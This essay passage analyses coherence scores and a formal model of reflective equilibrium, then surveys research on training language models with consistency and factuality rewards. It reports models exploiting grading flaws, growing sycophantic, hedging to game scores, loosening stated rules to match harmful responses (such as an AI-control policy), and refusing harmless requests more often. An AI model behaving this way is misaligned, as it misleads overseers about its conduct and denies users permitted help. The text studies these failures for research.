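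These weaker connections may be enough when coherence is used only as a test. But Angere's result holds for most, not all, cases in a simulation, and an author trying to raise a coherence score will look for the exceptions.

### Witnesses and authors

The inventors of these measures mostly wanted to know what agreement shows when reports come from separate sources, such as witnesses, instruments or memories. The idea goes back to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 described unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. The inventors did not intend any of the measures as a target for an author who chooses the claims, so it would be unfair to blame them for how the measures treat these moves.

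Lewis's reasoning is sound for witnesses. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and a witness has a 30 percent chance of naming the right one and otherwise names one of the others at random. If this witness names John, the probability that John did it is 30 percent. If a second, independent and equally reliable witness also names John, the probability rises to about 95 percent, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely name the same person. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 30 percent. The two reports are equally coherent in both cases, since they have the same content.

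In the usual probabilistic model, coherence among independent reports can make a claim more probable only if at least some of the reports already have some credibility on their own. Huemer and Olsson proved that if each report, taken alone, leaves the claim's probability unchanged, then any number of such independent reports together also leave it unchanged.

The claims in a philosophical view usually come from one author who has adjusted them to fit one another. They resemble the testimony of a witness who has repeated what another said, or a well-made novel, which, as Olsson remarks, can be more coherent than real life. A high score on any of the four measures therefore shows mainly that the author adjusted the claims well. The argument about the ancient Egyptians is more like the testimony of an independent witness, because someone could find it convincing without having heard of A, A+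 and B. None of the four measures assigns a higher score for that independence.

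## Does reflective equilibrium penalize these moves?

The probabilistic measures score a finished set of claims, and the scores do not depend on what its author believed beforehand. In reflective equilibrium, an author starts from earlier judgments and adjusts judgments and principles to fit one another. A score based on reflective equilibrium can therefore include a penalty for abandoning those earlier judgments.

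Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later applied it to justice. Someone who starts with the four population claims might try the total view, see that it implies that B is better than A, and then have to choose between the total view and claim 4.

Philosophers disagree about which judgments a person may start with. David Lewis would admit all of them, but the mainstream view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, admits only considered judgments. A person making such a judgment should be calm, as Rawls required, and should also be reasonably well informed and have no stake in the result.

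Informal descriptions of reflective equilibrium rarely specify how many judgments a person may give up for a neater theory. An author could therefore describe almost any revision, including all three moves, as a step toward equilibrium. We need a quantitative version of the method to find out whether it penalizes them.

### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supplied a version of reflective equilibrium that a computer can run. An assessor lists the sentences relevant to a topic, together with their negations and the valid arguments that connect them. The list and the arguments then stay fixed. A philosopher's position consists of the commitments, C, which are the sentences the philosopher accepts, and the theory, T, which is a consistent set of principles taken from the same list. The commitments may not include both a sentence and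 its negation, but they may still be jointly inconsistent, as the four population claims are.

The score of a position is

Z = αA·A(C,T) + αS·S(T) + αF·F(C|C0),

where C0 is the set of initial commitments and the three weights add up to 1. In the formulas below, N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

Account, A, measures how well the theory fits the commitments:

A(C,T) = 1 − (a/N)².

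Here a is a sum of penalties. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1, and each sentence that the theory implies but the author has no opinion on adds 0.3.

Systematicity, S, favors theories that imply a lot with few principles:

S(T) = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²,

where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves. A theory with no principles scores 0 by a special rule.

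Faithfulness, F, measures how much of the starting point survives:

F(C|C0) = 1 − (f/N)²,

where f is the number of initial commitments that the author has dropped or reversed.

In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues weight account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10. Their program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither raises the score.

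The trade-offs can be very fine, as an example with seven sentences shows. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. An author starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7, which are consistent. In one run, the program chooses 2 and 3 as the theory and reverses the commitment to 4 to fit. It then removes 3 from the theory, and finally from the commitments as well. That last step lowers faithfulness by about 0.006 and raises account by about 0.007. The author has given up two judgments that contradicted none of the author's other starting judgments, and now has a single principle that implies everything the author believes.

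### Hedging and empty claims

The model does penalize complete silence. An author who accepts nothing and has no theory gets full marks for account, since there are no commitments for the theory to mismatch, but gets 0 for systematicity under the special rule. If the author started with an opinion on every sentence, faithfulness is also 0, and the total with the original weights is only 0.35.

The special rule applies only to a theory with no principles. With one principle, p − 1 is 0, so systematicity is 1 whether the principle implies a hundred other sentences or none. As a theory's only principle, "Some populations are better than others" would score as high on systematicity as the total view. *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*, a chapter of a later assessment of the model, acknowledges this as a shortcoming.

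Dropping an initial commitment lowers faithfulness exactly as much as reversing it does. Each further commitment dropped or reversed lowers it by more than the last. If an author starts with all four population claims and drops them one by one, faithfulness falls from 1 to 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 and then 0. Because faithfulness has a weight of only 0.10, dropping the first claim lowers the total by less than 0.01.

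The 2021 formula also divides by the number of sentences on the whole list, not by the number of initial commitments. An author with four initial commitments on a list of 20 sentences could drop all four and still score 0.96 for faithfulness.

Weakening a claim counts as dropping it. If an author replaces claim 1 with "claim 1 or claim 4 is true", and the list includes that disjunction, faithfulness falls as much as if the author had simply dropped claim 1. The fixed list also gives some protection against rereading "better" as "better in some respect". The reread sentence has different implications, so it needs its own entry, and an author who switches to it has given up the original. But the program works only with labels, so a person has to notice that the meaning has changed.

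### Absurd consequences

Adding a strange new commitment doesn't lower the faithfulness score, because Beisbart and colleagues see no disadvantage in going beyond one's initial commitments. It does lower the account score if the theory doesn't imply the commitment. If the theory does imply it, accepting it removes the 0.3 penalty for having no opinion. So an author whose theory has an absurd consequence gains by accepting that consequence, as long as the author didn't start out denying it.

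If the theory stays the same, an author who started out denying the consequence has three options. Keeping the denial adds 1 to the account penalties. Suspending judgment adds 0.3 and loses one initial commitment. Accepting the consequence also loses one initial commitment but adds nothing to the account penalties, so it always scores higher than suspending judgment.

This is a reasonable rule against one kind of hedging, since an author who holds the total view gains nothing by professing no opinion on whether B is better than A. But it also encourages bullet-biting, and the formula doesn't measure how absurd a consequence is. Reversing "torturing people for fun is wrong" carries the same penalty as reversing a hesitant guess. Beisbart and colleagues note that people hold some commitments more firmly than others and that the model could easily include such differences, but they left them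 out to keep it simple.

### Scoring the four population claims

Suppose the list contains only the four population claims and their negations, and the author starts by accepting all four claims. The table gives the scores of several positions under three sets of weights. The first set is the original. The second comes from a later simulation study and assigns 0.55 to account, 0.35 to systematicity and 0.10 to faithfulness. The third assigns 0.20 to account, 0.10 to systematicity and 0.70 to faithfulness, to show what happens when faithfulness matters most.

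| Commitments | Theory | A | S | F | Original weights | More account | More faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four claims | Claims 1, 2, 3 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.963 |
| Claim 4 reversed | Claims 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.856 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| Claim 4 suspended | Claims 1, 2, 3 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.930 |
| Claim 4 suspended | Claim 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.906 | 0.856 | 0.906 |
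| Only claims 2 and 3 | Claim 3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.813 |
| Only claim 3 | Claim 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.606 |
| None | Claim 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.299 |
| None | None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.350 | 0.550 | 0.200 |

With the original weights, an author scores higher by suspending judgment on claim 4 and offering a one-claim theory (0.906) than by reversing claim 4 (0.856). The highest score of any position, 0.953, goes to an author who keeps two claims and presents one of them as the theory. This position is much like the hedge in the first section, which doesn't settle whether A or B is better. Even an author who accepts none of the claims can score 0.898, because a theory in the model can contain a principle that the author isn't committed to.

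When account has more weight than systematicity, reversing claim 4 narrowly beats suspending it, but the best position is even thinner. In that position, the author keeps only one claim and uses it as the theory. When faithfulness has more weight than account, keeping the contradiction beats reversing claim 4.

These results depend on the short list, which contains no general principle. Suppose the assessor adds the total view and the view with a critical level of 5. The total view implies claims 1, 2 and 3 and the negation of claim 4, while the critical-level view implies claims 2, 3 and 4 and the negation of claim 1. With the original weights, an author who adopts either view and accepts everything it implies scores 0.997, compared with 0.979 for the best hedge. The model now favors a substantive theory, as its designers intended.

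However, it doesn't determine which theory to choose. The author who concludes that B is better and the author who adopts a threshold get the same score, because each has one principle and has reversed one initial commitment. An independent argument for the threshold would change the score only if the assessor had put its premises on the list.

### Simulations

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model on a much larger scale in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They generated 200 random sets of arguments over lists of six to nine sentences, not counting negations, and combined each set with 20 random starting positions. They ran every combination with 36 sets of weights and four versions of the model, for a total of 576,000 setups (*Introduction*). The changes they tried included using unsquared penalties instead of squared ones and letting the program alter only one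 sentence at a time.

Roughly 55 percent of the starting positions were consistent. In the original version, 74 percent of the highest-scoring positions had consistent commitments, as did 73 percent of the positions where the program stopped. Freivogel and Cacean consider these rates satisfactory in *Consistency*. But about half of the highest-scoring positions were inconsistent when the starting position was inconsistent, compared with about 5 percent when it was consistent.

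So an author who maximizes this score will often keep a contradiction, since the formula has no separate term for the consistency of commitments. Account favors consistency only indirectly, because the theory has to be consistent and the commitments score better if they match it. According to the proofs in *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, with plain penalties the highest-scoring positions are always consistent if account outweighs faithfulness, but keep every initial commitment, including the contradictory ones, if faithfulness has the larger weight. In the original version, the change between these outcomes is gradual.

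The simulations also bear on thin theories. In the original version, 73 percent of the highest-scoring positions had maximum systematicity, while only about 12 percent had maximum account or maximum faithfulness. Freivogel and Cacean suspect that this is partly because any one-principle theory gets full marks for systematicity. In *Trivial Endpoints* they report that positions with just one commitment and one principle, which they call trivial endpoints, made up 0.9 percent of the highest-scoring positions in the original version and 8 percent in the version with plain penalties. The share tended to fall as lists got longer.

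That is better than the population example suggests, probably because principles on the random lists often implied something else. But the count includes only the most extreme hedges, so it excludes an author who keeps two of four claims.

The ideal outcome, which Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium, is a position that has the highest possible score and whose theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. In *Full RE States*, 11.5 percent of the highest-scoring positions met this standard in the original version and 27.5 percent did with plain penalties. These percentages are averages over 36 sets of weights, many of which nobody would choose. In *Summary*, Freivogel and Cacean conclude that performance depends crucially on details such as the weights, the arguments and the starting positions, and they don't recommend one version over the others.

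They also caution against extending the results to realistic cases. A reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem needed 25 sentences, which an author can accept, reject or leave open in about 850 billion combinations. The original program would have to compare all of these combinations each time it revised the commitments.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, asked whether people who start from different positions end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 sets of arguments over seven sentences, each with two random starting positions. He used the weights in the table's "more account" column because they often led to full equilibria. In 2,444 of the pairs, each starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those (27 percent) both positions led to the same one.

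He also counted a weaker form of agreement, in which all the commitments in both sets could be true together. Of the pairs he compared, 7 percent of the starting pairs and 31 percent of the final pairs were compatible in this way. The increase is progress, but two positions can be compatible because one author has no view on a question the other answers, so compatibility doesn't show that they reached the same answers.

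In another test, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each of 30 sets of arguments. For a typical set, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only about 22 different equilibria. He argues that this answers the charge that anything goes, at least for whole positions. The result is less comforting for single sentences, because in all 30 cases every sentence on the list appeared in some full equilibrium, and so did its negation.

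Freivogel doesn't think this is a serious problem, because real people who discovered such a disagreement would have reason to keep revising, while the authors in the model can't react to one another. But it means the starting position can determine the answer to any question on the list.

### Bad starting points

If so much depends on the starting position, faithfulness may do little more than protect an author's initial prejudices. Philosophers have made this objection to reflective equilibrium since the 1970s, and Kelly and McGrath's example of a believer in random killing is one version of it.

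Reducing the weight on faithfulness is an obvious response, but it also lowers the penalty for abandoning good judgments. At a weight of zero, as Freivogel and Cacean point out, the highest-scoring positions are exactly those that combine a one-principle theory with commitments to all its implications. Any consistent principle will do. They left this setting out of their simulations because the model breaks down there.

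Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, respond by making the method more demanding. They point out that commitments need not be intuitions, since some come from perception, memory or earlier theorizing. A person can also have an intuition while judging it false, in which case it shouldn't enter the process. They are wary of Rawls's filters for starting judgments, which critics say already take a moral position, for instance by excluding judgments made while upset.

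Beisbart and Brun would instead have the author use background theories about the sources of commitments to decide which commitments have some credibility apart from how well they fit the rest. For example, a psychological theory of memory might explain when memories are accurate, and a theory of moral intuition might explain when prejudice or upbringing distorts it. These theories need justification too, which Beisbart and Brun think should also come from reflective equilibrium. They add that the process puts pressure on authors to revise their commitments, which may remove some bad ones.

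This reply would help against many ordinary prejudices. If someone learns that people with their upbringing have a certain moral reaction whatever the facts of the case, they have a reason to distrust that reaction, even if it fits everything else they believe. The reply is less decisive against the believer in random killing, who might also have a background theory that his own moral judgments are always reliable. Beisbart and Brun could answer that this theory must itself fit what he knows about human error. That requirement makes his defense harder to maintain, but perhaps not impossible.

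The formal model includes little of this. An assessor can build a background theory into the fixed arguments, but every initial commitment still counts equally, however unreliable its source. The simulations therefore test a simpler method than the one Beisbart and Brun defend.

### Choosing one's own starting point

The discussion so far has taken the initial commitments as given. If a language model, or any other author, can write them after learning how the score works, it can avoid any faithfulness penalty. The author can choose any single consistent principle, even "People are morally required to kill at random now and then", list it and all its implications as initial commitments, and never change anything. Account, systematicity and faithfulness are then all 1, and so is the total.

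Leaving out an inconvenient judgment is harder to spot than that trick. If the author in the population example omits claim 4 at the start and later denies it, the denial counts as an addition and does not reduce faithfulness.

The choice of starting judgments can also decide between rival theories. On the longer list, the total view and the critical-level view tied at 0.997. If we add the judgment that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, both to the list and to the initial commitments, the total view has to reverse it and the critical-level view doesn't, so the critical-level view leads by 0.998 to 0.992. If we then add the judgment that creating one person in torment is worse than creating ten people at level 2, the critical-level view has to reverse that one, and the two theories tie again at 0.994. Both judgments seem reasonable, but an author who wanted a threshold would think to include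 only the first.

Faithfulness limits these moves only if the initial commitments are anchors, meaning judgments fixed before the scoring that the author can't rewrite to improve the score. An assessor could, for instance, collect an author's judgments about many cases before revealing which theories are under discussion. The mainstream view of considered judgments gives some support to this requirement, since it excludes judgments from people who stand to gain from the result, and an author who picks initial commitments to raise a score stands to gain.

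## What do language models do when rewarded for consistency or for avoiding error?

Training makes a language model's high-scoring answers more frequent however the model arrived at them, so the model can learn to exploit a score without information about how the score is calculated. Researchers have trained models, or small classifiers attached to them, on several rewards for consistency or for avoiding error. The experiments used film reviews, trivia, arithmetic, safety rules and short moral dilemmas. None measured philosophical work directly, so applying the results to theories of population ethics requires a further inference.

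### A probe that could answer 0.5 to everything

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model has learned without relying on its answers. A model trained to imitate people can repeat their mistakes, and one trained to please raters can make errors the raters don't notice.

They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a text). For each yes-no question, they wrote one statement with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives these statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Since exactly one of them is true, the probabilities should add up to 1, and the consistency loss measures how far they are from doing so:

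L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]².

Training lowers this loss without anyone supplying the right answers. But a probe that gives 0.5 to every statement already has a loss of 0. This is a degenerate solution, one that satisfies the training objective but carries no useful information. Such a probe resembles the author who suspends judgment on all four population claims.

Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term, which is large when the probe commits to neither answer:

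L_confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The total loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the questions. For a single question, it works out as follows.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why the confidence term would not work by itself, since a probe could satisfy it by calling every statement false.

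Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a classifier trained on the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

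However, the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "yes", so a probe that gets every answer wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every answer right. For their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, though they also described a way to choose, in principle, without knowing the answers.

### Confident answers about the wrong thing

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that each question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. The problem therefore goes well beyond a reversal of yes and no. The probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with the property, and the reverse for the rest. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the total loss is 0.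 A second theorem shows that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be turned into one that gives any set of answers with the same loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find one. To test that, Farquhar and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Probes that had done well on the ordinary prompts classified these reviews no better than chance. In many runs, the probe had learned to identify the added word perfectly.

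A more realistic prompt described a character named Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was also random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, on classifying short texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's general outlook but not her answer. Nearly half the probes still learned to predict her opinion about the texts on companies.

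These experiments added the distraction on purpose, and the probes did find the right answers in ordinary prompts. But Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard statistical method with no consistency term made much the same predictions as the probe. This suggests that the probe succeeded because truth happened to be the most prominent feature of those activations, rather than because truth is consistent. In a list of philosophical claims, the most prominent feature might be a claim's school of thought, or whether most philosophers accept it.

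The confidence term therefore removes one form of hedging but does not favor true answers over false ones. Any firm and consistent set of answers passes, much as Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula would pass a consistency check.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer notion of coherence. Their method starts with unlabeled items, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. Most of the score comes from mutual predictability, or how confidently the model can infer each label after seeing all the others:

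P(D) = sum over all items i of log P(label i, given item i and all the other labeled items).

The score is high if the labels seem to follow a single concept, such as mathematical correctness. It is also high if every label is the same, because each one is then easy to guess. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues subtract the number of logical conflicts among the labels. For the math problems, labels conflict if they mark two different answers to the same problem as true. For pairs of chatbot responses, "A is better than B" conflicts with "B is better than A".

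Taken literally, the rule for math problems stops the search from labeling every answer true but not from labeling every answer false, because then no two conflicting answers are both labeled true. Evidently this didn't happen, since the labels were accurate. The search begins with eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, repairs any conflict by trying the consistent alternatives, and sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score so that it doesn't get stuck early.

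Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels on a test of common misconceptions and one of mathematical correctness. They did better than models trained on crowd workers' labels at judging which chatbot response was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about the same on average as a version trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

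These are the most encouraging results for training on coherence, but they depend on the model already having the right concept. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favors the sun. For philosophy, the method would presumably bring out whatever the model already treats as good philosophy, which could be sound argument or a style of writing that often accompanies it.

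Another of their tests shows that consistency can be a poor guide to accuracy. Five people read pairs of blog posts and judged which post in each pair was written by a man. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60 percent were right on the test questions, compared with 80 percent for the method.

### Trivial solutions

Rewarding consistency across a model's answers has become a research program. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers usually score each answer by itself and so miss faults that appear only when answers are compared. For example, a model might praise an essay when the user claims to like it and criticize the same essay when the user claims to dislike it, though either response could look reasonable alone.

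Pres and colleagues propose rewarding a model based on how its answers to related questions compare. In the simplest version, the reward is 0 if the answers are related as required and −1 if they aren't. When the answers are required to match, as with two wordings of one question, a model can get the best possible score by giving the same empty answer to everything. They warn of such trivial solutions, including models that become so conservative that they never contradict themselves. They recommend combining the consistency reward with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from where it started.

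Some relations are harder to satisfy with an empty answer. In another of their examples, the model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and then has to reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Giving both statements the same answer would fail. But the rule as they write it is too strong, because it requires opposite answers whenever two statements contradict each other, and both can be false, as with "Lima is the capital of Chile" and "Quito is the capital of Chile."

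### Keeping a rule by loosening it

Changing either a principle or a practice can remove a contradiction between them. Some of the same researchers tested both approaches in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026). They asked a model with 8 billion parameters how it handles a type of request, separately gave it a request of that type, and rewarded it when its description matched its response. Explanation training changes only the stated rule, while behavior training changes only the responses to requests.

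The first test of explanation training used imaginary biased coins. The model had already learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for each coin, and explanation training rewarded it for stating a bias that made its own sequences likely. This reward penalizes vague answers. If a coin comes up heads 90 percent of the time, stating 0.5 earns an average of −0.69 per flip, while stating 0.9 earns −0.33. After training, the stated biases matched the actual ones much better, including for coins left out of explanation training.

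Rules in ordinary language were harder. Without safeguards, the models often ended up giving the same rule, "be safe", for every type of request. The rule might have been accurate in some sense, but nobody could use it to predict what a model would do. The researchers made several changes to prevent this:

1. They grouped requests into broad categories that didn't overlap, so that different requests called for different rules.
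2. They asked for specific things that the model would and would not write.
3. They replaced a single judge with eight copies of the model, whose instructions favored or opposed utilitarianism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and care ethics. A vague rule should divide such a jury, while a precise one should not.
4. When training behavior, they added a reward for engaging with requests that the rule didn't forbid, because a model that claims to refuse everything and then does so is perfectly consistent.

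With these safeguards, explanation training no longer produced empty rules, but it produced looser ones. In one example, a user asked the model to pick out minority candidates from university applications who might struggle with the institution's traditional values. The original rule forbade promoting discrimination, yet the model offered to help, and the jury gave the rule and response together a score of 0. After explanation training, the model still offered to help, but its rule now forbade only such things as suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures, and the jury gave a score of 1.

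In another example, a user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritize. The response supplied the policy and did not match the original rule on human control over AI. The new rule, still nominally about human control over AI, prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems and committing suicide. All eight jurors approved it, although they were instructed to reject any rule unrelated to the request.

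Whether loosening the rule is too easy a way to become consistent depends on what the rule is for. The looser rule described the model's behavior more accurately than the old one. Pres and colleagues had another company's model write requests that the first model should refuse according to its stated rule. The first model refused 36 percent of them before explanation training and 92 percent afterward. So the new rules still excluded some requests, and a developer could learn from them that the model was willing to assess candidates in this way.

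The looser rule was a worse standard of conduct, though. It made the model consistent by requiring less of it. A philosopher does something similar by replacing "lying is always wrong" with "perjury is always wrong" after deciding that white lies are fine. The new principle is consistent with that verdict and still has content, but it doesn't cover most lies.

Behavior training kept the demanding rule and changed the model's conduct. It cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful responses from 15 to 0.5 percent, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 1 to 10 percent.

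The safeguards need suitable test cases. When the researchers tried the method on another model, which rarely refused anything, the data contained too few refusals to distinguish a vague rule from a specific one. Someone assessing a philosophical principle has a similar problem if everybody agrees on all the cases under discussion.

### When the starting behavior is bad

A model can show the same fault consistently, which is a problem for Pres and colleagues' plan to remove faults by making models consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to have one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One kind trains the model on whichever of three answers it is most confident in. Another asks the model to improve its own draft. Two others train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would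 without the cue.

| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|
| Harmful behavior that spreads from narrow training, such as on risky financial advice | 72 percent |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | 63 percent |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews | 50 percent |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic | 25 percent |

A figure of 50 percent means no overall tendency, so consistency training usually reduced the first two faults and worsened the last, sycophancy. One of the methods that used misleading cues reduced exploitation of grading flaws by 55 percentage points on average and increased sycophancy by 19.

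Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each fault is. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the attempts to exploit grading varied greatly. Pressure to be consistent would then strengthen the sycophancy and disrupt the exploits. As evidence, they found that a small and a large model's answers differed about ten times as much for grading exploits as for sycophancy.

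Training a model on one of its own answers to each prompt, without comparing or scoring any, reduced the first two faults about as well, so some of the benefit did not come from selecting consistent answers. This training left sycophancy almost unchanged, while having the model refine its drafts increased sycophancy by almost 8 points. Selecting or refining answers therefore seems to have made sycophancy worse.

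The result has limits. The faults were artificial, and other models did much of the grading. Models that had already had ordinary training to follow instructions showed almost no increase in sycophancy. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with one of the same methods, apparently because their models mostly answered honestly when the misleading cue was absent, so there was good behavior to reinforce.

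This dependence on the starting point resembles the difficulty with reflective equilibrium. Africa and Mani did not study hedging, but their explanation suggests that consistency training could strengthen a model's habit of answering every philosophical question with the same noncommittal survey of positions, because those answers would change very little when the questions were reworded.

### Rewarding good moral arguments

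De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) ran the experiment closest to philosophy, reported in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They rewarded a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas, hoping that it would also judge better. They did not reward consistency, but it improved after training, while other measures of moral judgment did not.

They began by making sure that the dilemmas were real conflicts. If a dilemma allows a compromise that satisfies everyone, a model can recommend the compromise and avoid the choice. A large model found dilemmas in four classic novels and translated each one into logical form, with a premise P about the situation and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of formal conditions can all hold, then checked three things:

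1. P and D₁ can hold together.
2. P and D₂ can hold together.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold.

Suppose a family has one horse, and tonight somebody must ride east to fetch a doctor and somebody must ride west to warn the neighbors of a flood. The family can do either, but not both. The four population claims conflict in a similar way. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed.

The solver checked only the translation, not the novel, so the dilemma would still pass if the translation left out a second horse. The solver also treated both duties as absolute, so it couldn't represent saving a life as more important than keeping a promise. It showed that the duties conflicted in the translation, but the model alone had to decide how to resolve the conflict.

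The model being trained was a small version of Google's Gemma 4, with 4.5 billion effective parameters. For each dilemma, it wrote eight arguments from an assigned standpoint, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The same model then judged every pair of arguments in both orders, making 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more often earned a higher reward, with a deduction for being longer than the others.

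A model that grades itself might reward almost anything, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the model's preferences with human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. Before training, the model chose the same argument regardless of order in about two-thirds of the pairs, and its choices matched the human raters' in 78.5 percent of those. Agreement was close to chance where people were nearly evenly divided and above 93 percent where they had a strong preference.

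They then tested the trained model on moral questions that it hadn't seen in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reordered (ambiguous cases) | 14.3 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Indirect answers to people seeking advice | 25.5 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Sides with whichever person is telling the story | 45.3 percent | 44.0 percent |
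| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 percent | 7.5 percent |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5 percent | 53.4 percent |

The trained model was firmer and more stable, but no better at resisting the person it was talking to. It did slightly worse on the fables, the only task with an agreed right answer, and the drop was larger than one would expect from the choice of fables alone.

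The third measure in the table also tests a kind of consistency. It presents the same conflict from each person's point of view, and a model fails if it tells both people they are in the right. A check that only reorders the options would have missed this contradiction. So the experiment separates two kinds of consistency, as well as consistency from validity.

The gain also did not extend to judging arguments, where the trained model was less consistent than before. Its preference between two arguments depended on their order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent.

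Training also changed how the model wrote. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. Within each group of eight arguments, the judge rewarded "must" and similar words more than any other stylistic feature the researchers tracked. But "may" and "might" also became more common, and the model called dilemmas ambiguous slightly more often, so it hadn't simply turned dogmatic.

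These results suggest that training on a proxy does not always push a model toward vagueness. Here the reward greatly reduced hedging. Indirect answers fell by 19 points when the model graded its own answers, and by 10.6 points when a larger model that took no part in the training graded them. A likely reason is that the reward compared arguments with one another, and arguments that reach no verdict tend to lose. The ban on compromises may also have helped.

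But a model could also take an easy route to decisiveness. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will rely on the easiest premise to find, which is whatever the user has just claimed. They haven't tested whether decisiveness and reliance on the user's claims rise together during training, but they found both without any training when they put four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt. Its verdicts then changed with the order in only 2.1 percent of the ambiguous cases, and almost none of its advice was indirect. It sided with the storyteller less often (26.8 percent), but it accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases.

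De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used one small model and trained each version only once. Two variants of the training, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, gave similar results. No person evaluated the model's arguments, and no version learned from an independent judge, so the change in style might occur only in models that grade themselves. The novels were all Western and from the nineteenth century. In the tests, the model judged single cases, so the results don't show whether it would accept an absurd consequence to defend a general theory.

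### Rewards for avoiding false claims

A consistency reward doesn't depend on whether a model's claims are true. A reward for avoiding factual errors does, but a model can score higher on it by telling the reader less. The usual way to score a long answer is to break it into separate claims, check each one against a source, and calculate precision, the share of claims that the source supports. An answer with 18 correct claims and two wrong ones has a precision of 90 percent, while an answer with a single correct claim has a precision of 100 percent.

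In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that models trained with an automatic factuality score as the reward learned to exploit it, for instance by giving less detailed or less relevant answers. They combined precision with separate rewards for detail and relevance, because a model rewarded only for precision and detail could add true statements that don't help to answer the question. Averaged over six tests, the resulting model made false claims at a rate 23.1 percentage points lower than before, gave 23 percent more detail and was no less helpful overall.

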